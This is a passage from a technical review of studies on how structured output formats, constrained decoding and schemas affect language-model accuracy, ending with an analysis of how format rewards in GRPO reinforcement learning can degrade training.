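The comparison with the reasoning field is the relevant one for the format's effect on accuracy, but it is less reliable than it looks. The column is labelled constrained decoding, yet LLaMA's scores on GSM8K and Last Letter match those Tam and colleagues reported for JSON requested in the prompt but not enforced. Nguyen and colleagues took some of their figures from that study. For Gemma, reasoning freely first raised the score by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 19.4 on Last Letter, and made no difference on Shuffled Objects.

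The choice of trigger matters a great deal. An earlier version of the method also switched when the model wrote an opening brace, the first character of a JSON object. It did more than 30% worse on GSM8K than the version that waits for the end of the text, because braces are common in mathematical notation, as in `\frac{12}{10}`, and often triggered the switch in the middle of the reasoning. The early switch did little harm on classification tasks.

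A drawback of waiting for the end is that an answer may reach the length limit before the trigger appears, in which case the published pseudocode returns it without any JSON. Nguyen and colleagues report that every output parsed, so they must have set the limit high enough or handled this case separately.

They also found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised the fixed-phrase scores but lowered the mode-switch scores. Their explanation, that the examples taught the models to write "answer is:" more reliably, accounts for the rise but not the fall.

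Still, the results add to Lee and colleagues' finding that masking produces incoherent text when the prompt doesn't mention the format. Nguyen and colleagues used nearly the same setup but started the mask after the reasoning, and the output was coherent and usually at least as accurate as the alternatives. A model that has just written "Her earnings are $460" needs little instruction to fill in a field called `final_answer`.

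### CRANE's scores

Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, whose answers are formulas. Nine models averaged 31.6% with a chain of thought and no mask, and 36.7% with CRANE. Every model improved, by between 2 and 10 points. Masking the whole output, with room only for the formula, gave 28.3%, but that comparison mostly measures the loss of the chain of thought.

CRANE also raised the share of well-formed formulas from 89% to 94%, about as much as it raised accuracy, so some of the accuracy gain comes from well-formed output rather than better reasoning. That can't explain all of the improvement, because Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30% to 33% with no change in its share of well-formed formulas. The mask also blocked variable names that didn't appear in the problem, which could have turned a few wrong formulas into right ones. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests a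 test of about 100 questions, so a three-point gain may be only three more correct answers.

FOLIO, the second benchmark, gives better evidence that free reasoning itself helps. Models had to translate 203 arguments from English into formal logic, and a theorem prover then checked the result.

| Model | Chain of thought, no mask (%) | Mask throughout (%) | CRANE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
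| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 46.3 |

The masked condition let the models reason in comments inside the logic program, much like a reasoning field in JSON. CRANE produced valid programs no more often than the masked condition did, so its lead of 3 to 7 points must come from the content of its programs. Both methods beat the unmasked chain of thought, partly because up to 46% of the unmasked programs did not compile. This task requires output in formal logic, so there is no free-text score to compare against.

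The experiments also gave the models few tokens for reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues capped outputs at 600 tokens on GSM-Symbolic and 800 on FOLIO, and several of the GSM-Symbolic models, including QwQ-32B, were designed to reason at length.

Nguyen and colleagues object that CRANE still constrains part of the reasoning. Its grammar for GSM-Symbolic has no `round()`, so a model that needs to round a number in an intermediate formula may misuse the permitted `int()` instead. The objection is reasonable. They report gains of up to 32% over CRANE from waiting until the reasoning ends to constrain the output, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. They took CRANE's scores from the original paper, where software compared each formula with the reference answer, and marked their own outputs by hand because they found that the reference answers were not always valid.

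### Writing a draft before a masked answer

Reddy and colleagues report the most striking gains. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 15.24% under ordinary masking and 39.04% when it wrote a free draft first. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.36% to 73.92%. Four larger models gained between 2 and 11 points. In both conditions, the schema put a list of `steps` before the answer, so the gains don't come from adding a chain of thought to a format that lacked one.

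The paper gives no free-text accuracy for GSM8K, however, so there is no way to tell how much of the format cost the draft removed. It does give free-text scores for MATH-500:

| Model size | Free draft (%) | Mask only (%) | Draft, then mask (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 74% |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 76% |
| 3B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 64% |
| 7B | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 33% |
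| 8B | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 60% |
| 14B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 39% |

On average, the mask cost 23 points and the draft recovered 13 of them. A loss of 10 points remained, although two passes removed the whole loss on MATH-500 in Lee and colleagues' tests. The initial loss was also about twice the 11-point average for Lee and colleagues' open models on MATH-500 with enforced JSON, although one of those models, SmolLM3-3B, lost 23 points as well. (Scores also differ between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the 1B model's free-text accuracy is 16.4%.)

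Part of the gain comes from writing more. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens, the 1.5B model's gain fell from 23 points to 3, although half of a 600-token budget is a tight limit for a draft. The 1B model's gain fell from 14 points to 9, and the 8B model's from 6 to about 4.

The draft method also lets a developer sample many drafts, take a majority vote on the answer, and convert only the winner. With 13 drafts, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78% to 83%. Voting over 13 answers generated with ordinary masking raised masking's accuracy from 64% to 73%. By these figures, masking gained more from the extra samples but remained 10 points behind, although Reddy and colleagues say their method benefits more.

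They attribute the loss to the "projection tax", the total distortion from the mask, so their theory suggests choosing the draft whose JSON incurs the least tax. But a low tax is a poor guide to which draft is correct. With five drafts, this rule gave the 3B model 47.0% and the 8B model 35.2%, only 0.2 points above the scores with a single draft. Majority voting gave 50.0% and 39.4%.

Reddy and colleagues also argue that a thinking phase is not enough to remove the loss. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free text but 51.2% when it thought freely and then answered under the mask. When the same model wrote the draft and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the JSON, the score was 62.6%. They conclude that masking even the final answer does substantial harm. But both setups applied the mask only after free reasoning, and they differed in which model wrote the masked part, so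 Qwen may have scored higher because it was better at JSON. In Lee and colleagues' tests, where one model did both parts, there was almost no loss on MATH-500 when the model thought first.

### Why might free reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues suggest that a format request changes the length of a model's visible reasoning, but not how much it thinks. The evidence for the change in length is in the previous section, where formatted answers were usually shorter and large changes in length went with more errors.

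Across more than 28,000 questions that models answered both in free text and in a required format, the lengths of the thinking in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.72, so a question that led to long thinking in one condition usually did in the other. Words such as "JSON" or "structure" appeared in at most 3% of the sentences in the thinking when the prompt required a format, and in less than 1% when it asked for free text. The models seem to have worked on the problem while thinking and dealt with the format afterwards.

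This fits the recovery results well, but the link between answer length and errors is only a correlation. The match in thinking lengths is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the format had made every thinking phase 20% shorter, the correlation would still be 0.72, because it measures whether the lengths rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. The comparison also excludes the questions where the thinking hit the token limit, which are probably among the hardest.

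The draft experiments come closer to a causal test because Reddy and colleagues controlled the drafts' length. On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model's final accuracy was 28.6% with no draft, and 29.2%, 30.5%, 34.8% and 35.0% with drafts limited to 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. So giving the model less room to reason lowers accuracy. But a draft cut off mid-sentence is different from reasoning the model keeps brief because it is writing JSON. A more direct test would be to request free-text answers as short as the JSON ones and check whether accuracy falls by the same amount.

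### Correct answers lost in conversion

When a model reasons freely first and then converts its draft into the required format, the conversion can introduce errors. On MATH-500, Reddy and colleagues found that 16% to 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong or unusable final answer in the four models they report, while at most 3.3% of wrong drafts led to a correct one. Conversion therefore accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss.

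Those are high error rates for what is mostly copying. Invalid JSON can't be the main reason, because 97% to 100% of the outputs in a separate run matched the schema. The second pass also had to write out the steps again before the answer, which gave it more chances to make a mistake or hit the output limit.

Backslashes may also cause some of the loss, though Reddy and colleagues don't test this. Mathematical notation often uses commands such as `\frac` and `\sqrt`, but JSON gives the backslash a special meaning. A mask blocks `\sqrt` unless the model doubles the backslash. It allows `\frac` because `\f` is JSON's code for a page break, but a program reading the field gets a page break followed by "rac". A scorer that compares this text with the reference answer will mark a correct fraction wrong. Lee and colleagues' judge would probably have accepted such an answer, which may be why their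 second pass seemed so much more reliable.

Their second pass also caused errors. Qwen3-8B lost 36 points on ZebraLogic when it converted its answers to LaTeX from a prompt that contained the grammar but no examples. With two worked examples in the prompt, converted answers scored 3 to 5 points above free text. On MATH-500, Olmo 3.1-32B after thinking lost 13 to 22 points in XML, Markdown and LaTeX when the conversion prompt included the grammar, but at most half a point when the prompt had only examples. Both failures occurred without a mask. Developers who use two passes should therefore test the second one separately, by checking how often it preserves answers known to be correct.

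### Logic puzzles and long thinking

Eight of the eleven cases in which thinking made formatted answers worse were on ZebraLogic, although thinking improved formatted answers in 13 of the 24 comparisons there. The format seems to have contributed little to these declines. Olmo 3-7B's free-text score on these puzzles fell from 69.3% without thinking to 51.7% with it. Its score with a JSON request fell from 65.0% to 54.0%. Thinking lowered the JSON score by 11 points even though the loss from formatting had disappeared.

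The limit of 8,192 tokens is a likely cause. Logic puzzles require long chains of deductions, and a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning never gives an answer. A higher limit might remove many of these losses, but it would make each answer more expensive.

### Writing in LaTeX

Lee and colleagues also gave five models 500 writing tasks and had another language model score the results for quality. Asking for LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents, lowered the scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference in most cases (the worst loss became 16.1 points), so the judge was not simply penalising the LaTeX commands.

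Two passes reduced the average loss from 9.6 points to 3.9. With thinking on, a single pass lost an average of 10.7 points compared with free text, slightly more than with thinking off. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, did worst with thinking and two passes combined, losing 12.9 points against 6.5 with thinking alone.

The difference from mathematics makes sense if the format interferes with whatever the model writes inside it. Once the model has solved a mathematics problem in its thinking, it has very little left to write in JSON. It can plan an essay in its thinking, but it still has to compose the sentences in LaTeX. Two-pass generation lets it compose them in plain text first, but the second pass then has to convert the whole document and can drop or change something in any paragraph.

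## Which models and tasks still lose accuracy?

Small open models lose accuracy most consistently. Several newer hosted models lose none when the format is simple, though a long schema or a tight length limit can still greatly reduce their accuracy. On some tasks, a required format raises accuracy.

### Hosted models with a simple format

All six open models in Lee and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Of the four hosted models, only GPT-5-nano, the oldest, lost accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy from free text, in percentage points, when the prompt requested a format but the software did not enforce it. Each figure is an average across JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

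| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −2.8 | −1.7 | −11.0 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −1.4 | −1.5 | +10.4 | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.9 | +3.2 | +5.3 | +2.5 |

The logic puzzles account for most of GPT-5-nano's loss and all of GPT-5.4-nano's gain. On mathematics and science, no model changed by much more than three points. Enforcing JSON did not hurt Claude or Grok either: they scored 1.6 and 4.3 points above free text. (GPT-5.4-nano's collapse under enforced XML, described earlier, is the main exception to this resistance.)

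Nobody outside the companies knows why the newer models resist the loss. Lee and colleagues suggest that the developers may have trained them on structured output, that other training may have had the same effect, or that the resistance comes with scale. They also warn that four models from three providers are too few to generalise from, and all four are small and cheap.

### A large model

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. On GPQA, its score was 4.0 points lower in JSON. Neither loss is statistically significant (p = 0.09 and 0.17). Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to pool them after the fact. Adding a third set of 500 much harder mathematics questions, where the format made almost no difference,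 raises the pooled p-value to 0.17. With thinking turned on, the AIME gap narrowed to 2.3 points, or three problems.

Opus 4.7 may therefore lose a few points on hard questions, or none. Neither study covers the larger models that companies have released since.

Some of those newer models answer differently when asked for JSON, at least on questions with no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) measures how unusual each model's choices are on open prompts, with rarer answers scoring more bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.65 bits and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 0.16. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% in JSON. Less varied answers aren't necessarily less accurate, so this doesn't show that these models reason worse in JSON.

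### How much the schema asks for

Fan's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models answered 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. The prompt requested one of four JSON schemas, and no software enforced it:

- The minimal schema had only an answer field.
- The light schema had a reasoning field followed by an answer field.
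- The medium schema asked for an approach, then a list of steps with a calculation and a result for each, then the answer.
- The heavy schema took 1,774 characters to describe. It asked the model to restate and classify the problem, rate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values with their units, name likely pitfalls, and check every step.

| Model | Free text (%) | Minimal (%) | Light (%) | Medium (%) | Heavy (%) |
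|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

No model lost more than a point with the light schema, which is most like those in other studies. With the heavy schema, three of the four models lost between 14 and 31 points.

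GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17% with the minimal schema because it answered without a chain of thought, a familiar problem. The other models lost far less accuracy, probably because they wrote out their working in prose despite the instruction to reply only with JSON.

Haiku's large loss came mostly from the length limit. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens per reply, and the heavy schema used so many that the limit cut off 49% of Haiku's answers. In the main comparison, Haiku scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% with the heavy schema. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought the heavy-schema score to 84.0%, which reduced the loss from 36 points to under 5. Fan reports no failures to extract an answer, but the scorer falls back on the last number in the text, so it can treat a number from an unfinished calculation as the final answer. In Verma, an early score of 27.2% for Qwen3-8B was also too low because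 the limit had cut off the model's thinking.

The same Haiku model gained a point on MATH-500 in Lee and colleagues' tests, which used a simple schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Whether Haiku loses accuracy in JSON therefore depends heavily on the schema and the length limit.

The table's result for Sonnet is uncertain. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores under the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. But even if the service changed, accuracy fell only with the heavy schema, so the drop is still an effect of the format. If the later runs are representative, Sonnet also loses about 30 points.

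A long schema doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Prove What You Can* (2026) asked recent hosted models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to write out logical derivations in a detailed schema. Each goal, derivation and verdict in the schema begins with a free-text reasoning field. Compared with a simple two-field output, accuracy was within 0.1 points on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Both outputs were structured, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by switching from free text to structured output. Unlike this schema, Fan's heavy schema has no field for open-ended reasoning.

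### Does formatting compete with reasoning?

Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning. By this argument, the loss of accuracy ranges from none in a model with capacity to spare to large in one near its limit.

To test whether higher-capacity models lose less accuracy, Fan estimates a model's capacity for each hard benchmark from its average free-text accuracy on the others. JSON made little difference when that average was above 86%, but the losses were large when it was below 72%. Across 19 combinations of model and benchmark, higher capacity went with smaller losses (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.026), and correcting for Haiku's cut-off answers strengthened the correlation.

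But 17 of the 19 combinations come from four models, two of which date from 2024, so capacity is hard to separate from age or training. Using Sonnet's later scores would also weaken the relationship, because one of the most capable models would then have one of the largest losses.

A model can lose accuracy in a structured format even on a task it does well in free text. GPT-4o-mini scored 90% in free text at tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, but lost 24 points in JSON. The other three models changed by at most one point. Fan advises that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini was exactly at that threshold. The task is a harder version of Shuffled Objects, on which several models lost accuracy in the earlier experiments.

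A simpler explanation is that weaker models write less of their reasoning when they have to fill in a form. Fan's token counts for GPT-4o-mini partly support it:

| How GPT-4o-mini answered | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 752 | 60 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 436 | 51 |
| Heavy schema in the prompt | 852 | 34 |
| Forced function call | 328 | 10 |

A forced function call makes the model reply with only the function's arguments, so it can't write out its reasoning. When GPT-4o could choose whether to call the function, it usually wrote text alongside the call and lost no accuracy.

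Three of the four rows fit the simpler explanation, because shorter answers were less accurate. The heavy schema fits less well, since its answers were longer than the free-text answers and much less accurate. However, the model used many of those 852 tokens to restate the problem and list units, so it may still have written less mathematics.

Fan also asked for the heavy schema's content in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the short free-text prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the JSON version. The extra content accounts for about 9 points of the loss, and putting it in JSON for another 19. This is the best evidence that the form itself lowers accuracy. But the light schema also used brackets and quotation marks and did not lower accuracy, so the harm may instead come from breaking the working into small fields, where a model is less likely to write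 the intermediate lines it would write in prose. Counting the tokens of mathematics in each version would help decide between these explanations.

Fan's error analysis covers 81 answers that were right in free text and wrong with the heavy schema. The model left out reasoning in 30, made an arithmetic error in 22, and took the wrong approach in 21. Haiku accounts for 20 of the 30 omissions. The length limit explains these better than Fan's conclusion that Haiku stops reasoning early to fill in the fields, because the limit had cut off 45 of the roughly 47 answers Haiku got wrong.

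GPT-4o's errors fit the idea of competition better. It made arithmetic mistakes in 12 of its 21 failures, and the limit is not known to have affected it. But a model that puts several operations into one field could make the same mistakes just by skipping steps.

In a further test, the models reasoned in prose first and wrote JSON afterwards. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering most of the loss. But the JSON was also much simpler than the heavy schema. It resembled the medium schema, with which Haiku had scored 86.0% without reasoning in prose first, so the simpler schema could explain Haiku's whole improvement. GPT-4o-mini had scored 47.1% with the medium schema, so its improvement probably came partly from reasoning first.

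### Small models that give valid but wrong answers

Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop, but they start with the lowest accuracy. In Ray's experiment, described earlier, enforcing an answer-only schema on three such models made every output valid but lowered lenient accuracy by about 9 points. Each model answered 1,000 questions in each of five ways. The questions covered arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, Boolean logic and choosing arguments for a tool.

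Ray also counted outputs that matched the schema but contained a wrong answer. These rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all outputs with enforcement, mostly because wrong answers that would have been invalid now matched the schema. Before enforcement, about 31% of all outputs were both wrong and invalid, so software could at least have rejected them. Only about 9 of the 39 extra points reflect a fall in accuracy.

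The change still matters to a developer, because a program can retry when JSON is invalid but can't detect a wrong number in a valid object. In Ray's calendar test, a real calendar would have accepted every wrong entry.

The loss also occurred above 2 billion parameters. On the same kinds of question, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, and the share of its answers that were valid but wrong rose from 43.6% to 75.2%.

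In a smaller follow-up, four models scored much higher when they had room to reason. They scored 26.8% with an answer-only schema and 36.5% with a schema that also had a reasoning field. They scored 31.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 40.7% when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. The follow-up used only 20 questions of each type, but it suggests that much of the loss in the main experiment came from leaving no room for reasoning.

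### Correct answers that a program cannot read

Correct answers can be unusable when the format is not enforced. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked models to answer GSM8K problems as a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. Gemma-2-9B solved 88.4% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 95.7%, but both had a strict accuracy of zero because they wrapped every JSON object in a Markdown code block, which the parser could not read.

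The researchers, at a company called Alomana, were testing their own tool for rewriting prompts, which uses another language model to read the failures and revise the instructions. For Gemma, the crucial addition was a rule against code blocks. With revised prompts, strict accuracy rose to 87.4% for Gemma and 95.2% for GPT-4o, almost as high as the share of problems they had solved before. The scores of zero reflect the parser more than the models, since a developer could also have removed the code block with a line or two of software.

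Some formatting failures are harder to repair afterwards. On the MATH problems, the original prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to write its answers in LaTeX, whose backslashes often break JSON. A revised prompt asked for plain notation such as "3/4" and "sqrt(5)", which raised the share of valid outputs from 47.4% to 77.9% and strict accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%.

Galeone and colleagues also report poor results for constrained decoding, with strict accuracy between 15% and 52% on GSM8K. But the prompts in those runs did not mention the format. Constrained decoding can produce incoherent text when the prompt doesn't describe the format, and over half of Gemma's outputs in one run were exact duplicates. The results therefore don't show how constrained decoding would perform with a prompt that describes the JSON.

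### Choosing from a list or filling in an answer

When a task is to choose from a fixed list, a format can stop the model from giving an answer that isn't on the list. Tam and colleagues gave this as the reason Gemini 1.5 Flash scored twice as high in JSON mode as in free text on their diagnosis task.

A model can gain accuracy from a rigid format without reasoning better. SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on GPQA in free text, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 8.8 points higher with enforced LaTeX, and Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to limiting the answer to valid choices.

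A named field can also help a model state an answer it has already worked out. Nguyen and colleagues had six Qwen models reason freely about Last Letter problems, then write the answer in a second step as either plain text or JSON. Without masking, JSON answers scored 2.7 to 6.6 points higher than plain text for every model. The reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the gain must come from the second step. For two of the models, though, the gain was well within the reported spread in their scores.

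### Translating problems into logic

When the output is a program for other software to run, the format is part of the task. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski, 2025) tested 13 open models on translating problems into formal logic or arithmetic. A separate solver then worked out the answer, so the models only had to represent the problem correctly. A translation that the solver could not run counted as wrong.

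When the prompt contained no worked examples, masking raised accuracy on FOLIO's logic problems for all 13 models, from an average of about 11% to 30%. With five examples, the average rose less, from 24% to 32%, because the examples had already taught the models much of the syntax.

Without examples, masking raised the share of Gemma-2-9B's programs that ran from 41% to 90%, and the model's accuracy from 23% to 51%. About 56% of the programs that ran were correct with or without masking, so accuracy rose because the solver could read many more of the model's translations.

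For the smallest models, some of the gain may be luck. With the mask, 60% of Gemma-2-2B's programs ran and 21% gave the right answer, so about a third of those that ran were right. Guessing among FOLIO's three possible answers (true, false and uncertain) would do about as well.

Masking can also lower accuracy even when a model already produces correct syntax reliably. On GSM-Symbolic with five examples, the four models with 9 billion or more parameters wrote programs that ran at least 93% of the time without the mask, and all four lost accuracy with it. Qwen2.5-14B lost the most, falling from 56% to 36%, although 99% of its masked programs ran. Raspanti and colleagues attribute the losses to the way masking distorts a model's output. Their grammar may have made this worse because it forbids negative numbers and capital letters in variable names, so a model that starts to write either has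 to produce something else.

### Templates that make a model reason

A required reasoning field can help a model that would otherwise answer too quickly. On ZebraLogic, Olmo 3.1-32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies. The structured formats prevented this by including a reasoning section that the model had to fill in. When Lee and colleagues excluded the guesses, most of the model's gains from formatting disappeared.

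In free text, Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start with a table and fill in the cells before it had worked through the clues, so an early mistake spread through the rest of the puzzle. JSON made it reason in sequence first, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points.

The gains for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast are harder to explain. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles that it had solved only in a required format. Most of the free-text failures were reasoning errors, which rules out scoring as the main cause. The researchers suggest that the template helped the models apply the clues more reliably, but GPT-5-nano lost 11 points on the same puzzles with the template.

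The effect of a template can also depend on the subject. Fan tested Haiku on 100 law questions and 100 physics questions, using a schema that required an analysis of every option. Haiku gained 15 points on law, where comparing the options is a sensible way to find the answer, but lost 13 on physics, where the answer usually has to be calculated.

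## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards the format?

A format reward can make a model worse at its task, because training may favour a wrong answer in the required format over a correct answer that breaks it. Three studies from 2025 report such harm, and a fourth reports that a format reward improved results on every benchmark. Developers could often avoid the losses in earlier sections by changing the prompt, because those losses came from asking a finished model for a format, whereas a format reward changes the model itself.

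### The recipe from DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. Under fixed rules, the model earned an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for writing its reasoning between a pair of tags.

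A fixed format makes the answer easier for a verifier to find, since a base model may keep writing long after it has answered. Many later projects copied this approach, adding points for the right format or subtracting them for the wrong one.

Most of the studies below turn rewards into training with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several rollouts for the same question, and the algorithm compares each one's reward with those of the whole group:

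$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts, and $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A rollout with a reward of zero can therefore become more probable if most of the group scored lower.

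### Eight rollouts for one question

Suppose a model answers the Eliza problem eight times. It reaches 460 in four rollouts but puts the number in a box in only one of them. Two of the four wrong rollouts also have a box. These numbers are invented, and the verifier can find an answer with or without a box. Consider four ways to reward the group:

- Correctness only gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
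- The box penalty does the same for boxed answers but gives −1 to every answer without a box.
- Equal parts gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a box.
- The small format part gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a box.

The table shows the advantage of each kind of rollout.

| Rollout | Number | Correctness only | Box penalty | Equal parts | Small format part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
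| Correct, boxed | 1 | +1.00 | +2.12 | +1.88 | +1.16 |
| Correct, no box | 3 | +1.00 | −0.71 | +0.21 | +0.94 |
| Wrong, boxed | 2 | −1.00 | +0.71 | +0.21 | −0.88 |
| Wrong, no box | 2 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −1.46 | −1.11 |

With the box penalty, the eight rewards add up to −4, so their mean is −0.5. Training discourages a correct answer without a box because its reward of −1 is below the mean, and encourages a wrong answer in a box because its reward of 0 is above the mean. If the reward depends only on correctness, the mean is 0.5, and training instead encourages the correct answer and discourages the wrong one.

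Even with the box penalty, training most strongly reinforces the rollout that is both correct and boxed. The problem also shrinks as the model learns to use the box. Once all eight rollouts have one, the penalty no longer applies and the rewards depend only on correctness. The harm lasts only if the model has meanwhile lost something it doesn't regain, such as a tendency to try long or unusual solutions.

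Which answers training encourages depends on the size of the format reward. When format and correctness have equal weight, a correct answer without a box and a wrong answer with one get the same encouragement. With the small format weight, training encourages and discourages the same answers as it would with correctness alone, but still slightly favors the box. If format has weight $\lambda$ and correctness has weight $1 - \lambda$, training on this group begins to encourage wrong boxed answers when $\lambda$ passes 4/9, and to discourage correct unboxed ones when it passes 4/7.

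Even a small format weight can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the question is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, and four of them have a box. With the small format reward, the boxed answers get 0.1 and the others get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those separating right from wrong answers under correctness alone. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. If only correctness were rewarded, all eight answers would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. A model that fails on most of its training questions would therefore learn mainly about format, whatever the format weight.

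### A penalty for leaving out the box

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a reward for correctness only with one much like the box penalty, which gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by leaving the final answer out of a box. They used the correctness-only reward to train ten base models on problems from GSM8K and MATH, with eight rollouts per question. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

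With the penalty, Llama's responses grew rapidly early in training, but its accuracy did not improve and training eventually collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues show these results as training curves and do not quantify the loss in accuracy.

The researchers explain that many base models are bad at following a format early in training, so the penalty applies to many correct attempts, like the three correct, unboxed answers in the example. This explanation fits Llama, but the choice of prompt complicates the comparison. In the main experiments, Llama's prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention a box, because longer prompts had made weak models unstable. If the researchers kept that prompt for the penalty test, they penalized Llama for not using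 a box that the prompt never asked for. If they switched to the prompt that asks for a box, the prompt itself may have caused some of the instability.

Qwen's later decline needs another explanation, because the penalty makes no difference when every answer has a box. Zeng and colleagues limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, so the penalty may have fallen on rollouts that hit the limit while still reasoning and never got to the box. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, three are wrong, and one hits the limit. If only correctness is rewarded, the unfinished rollout has an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong answers. With the penalty, its advantage falls to −1.98, while that of the wrong answers rises to −0.54. Long attempts are the most likely to hit the limit, so the penalty would teach the model to reason briefly, and Qwen's reasoning did become shorter. The experiment did not test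 this explanation.

After training that rewarded only correctness, all ten models also scored between 3 and 9 points higher on IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

### Agents that stop acting

A format reward can do more damage when the model works as an agent, taking several actions before it answers, because each action is another chance to break the format.

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer two questions at once by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The model had to keep notes because the software deleted most of the earlier text after each turn. It marked its notes, search queries and answers with different tags. One version of the training based the reward only on whether the answers exactly matched the reference answers. The other also ended the turn and subtracted 1 point if the model used the wrong tags.

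The model trained with the format penalty learned faster at first but finished with a score of 0.466 out of 2, against 0.709 without the penalty. Each correct answer earns one point, so the models got about 23% and 35% of the questions right. The model trained with the penalty also used less text, with an average peak of 515 tokens against 640. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it learned valid syntax quickly but explored fewer ways to reason and kept worse notes.

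Both versions required the tags, since an answer with mismatched tags scored 0 even without the penalty. The experiment therefore compares two ways of enforcing the same format, scoring a malformed output 0 or deducting a point for it.

Training without the penalty suggests why losing a point might matter. At first, only about 55% of the model's actions were valid. That share rose, and the reward rose with it. Around step 150, the model began to search much less while its reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues think it may have done so to avoid format errors. After step 200, it searched more again, and its reward rose more sharply.

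A rough calculation shows how a penalty could make this avoidance permanent. Suppose each action has a 55% chance of being valid, and the first invalid one ends the attempt and costs a point. (This is harsher than *MEM1*, where an invalid action ends only the turn.) A model that answers at once and always guesses wrong averages −0.45. A model that searches twice and then answers needs three valid actions, which happens 17% of the time. Even if it then always gets both questions right, it averages 0.33 − 0.83 = −0.50, which is worse than guessing. Without the penalty, guessing earns nothing and searching averages 0.33, so the penalty discourages searching when the model most needs to practise it.

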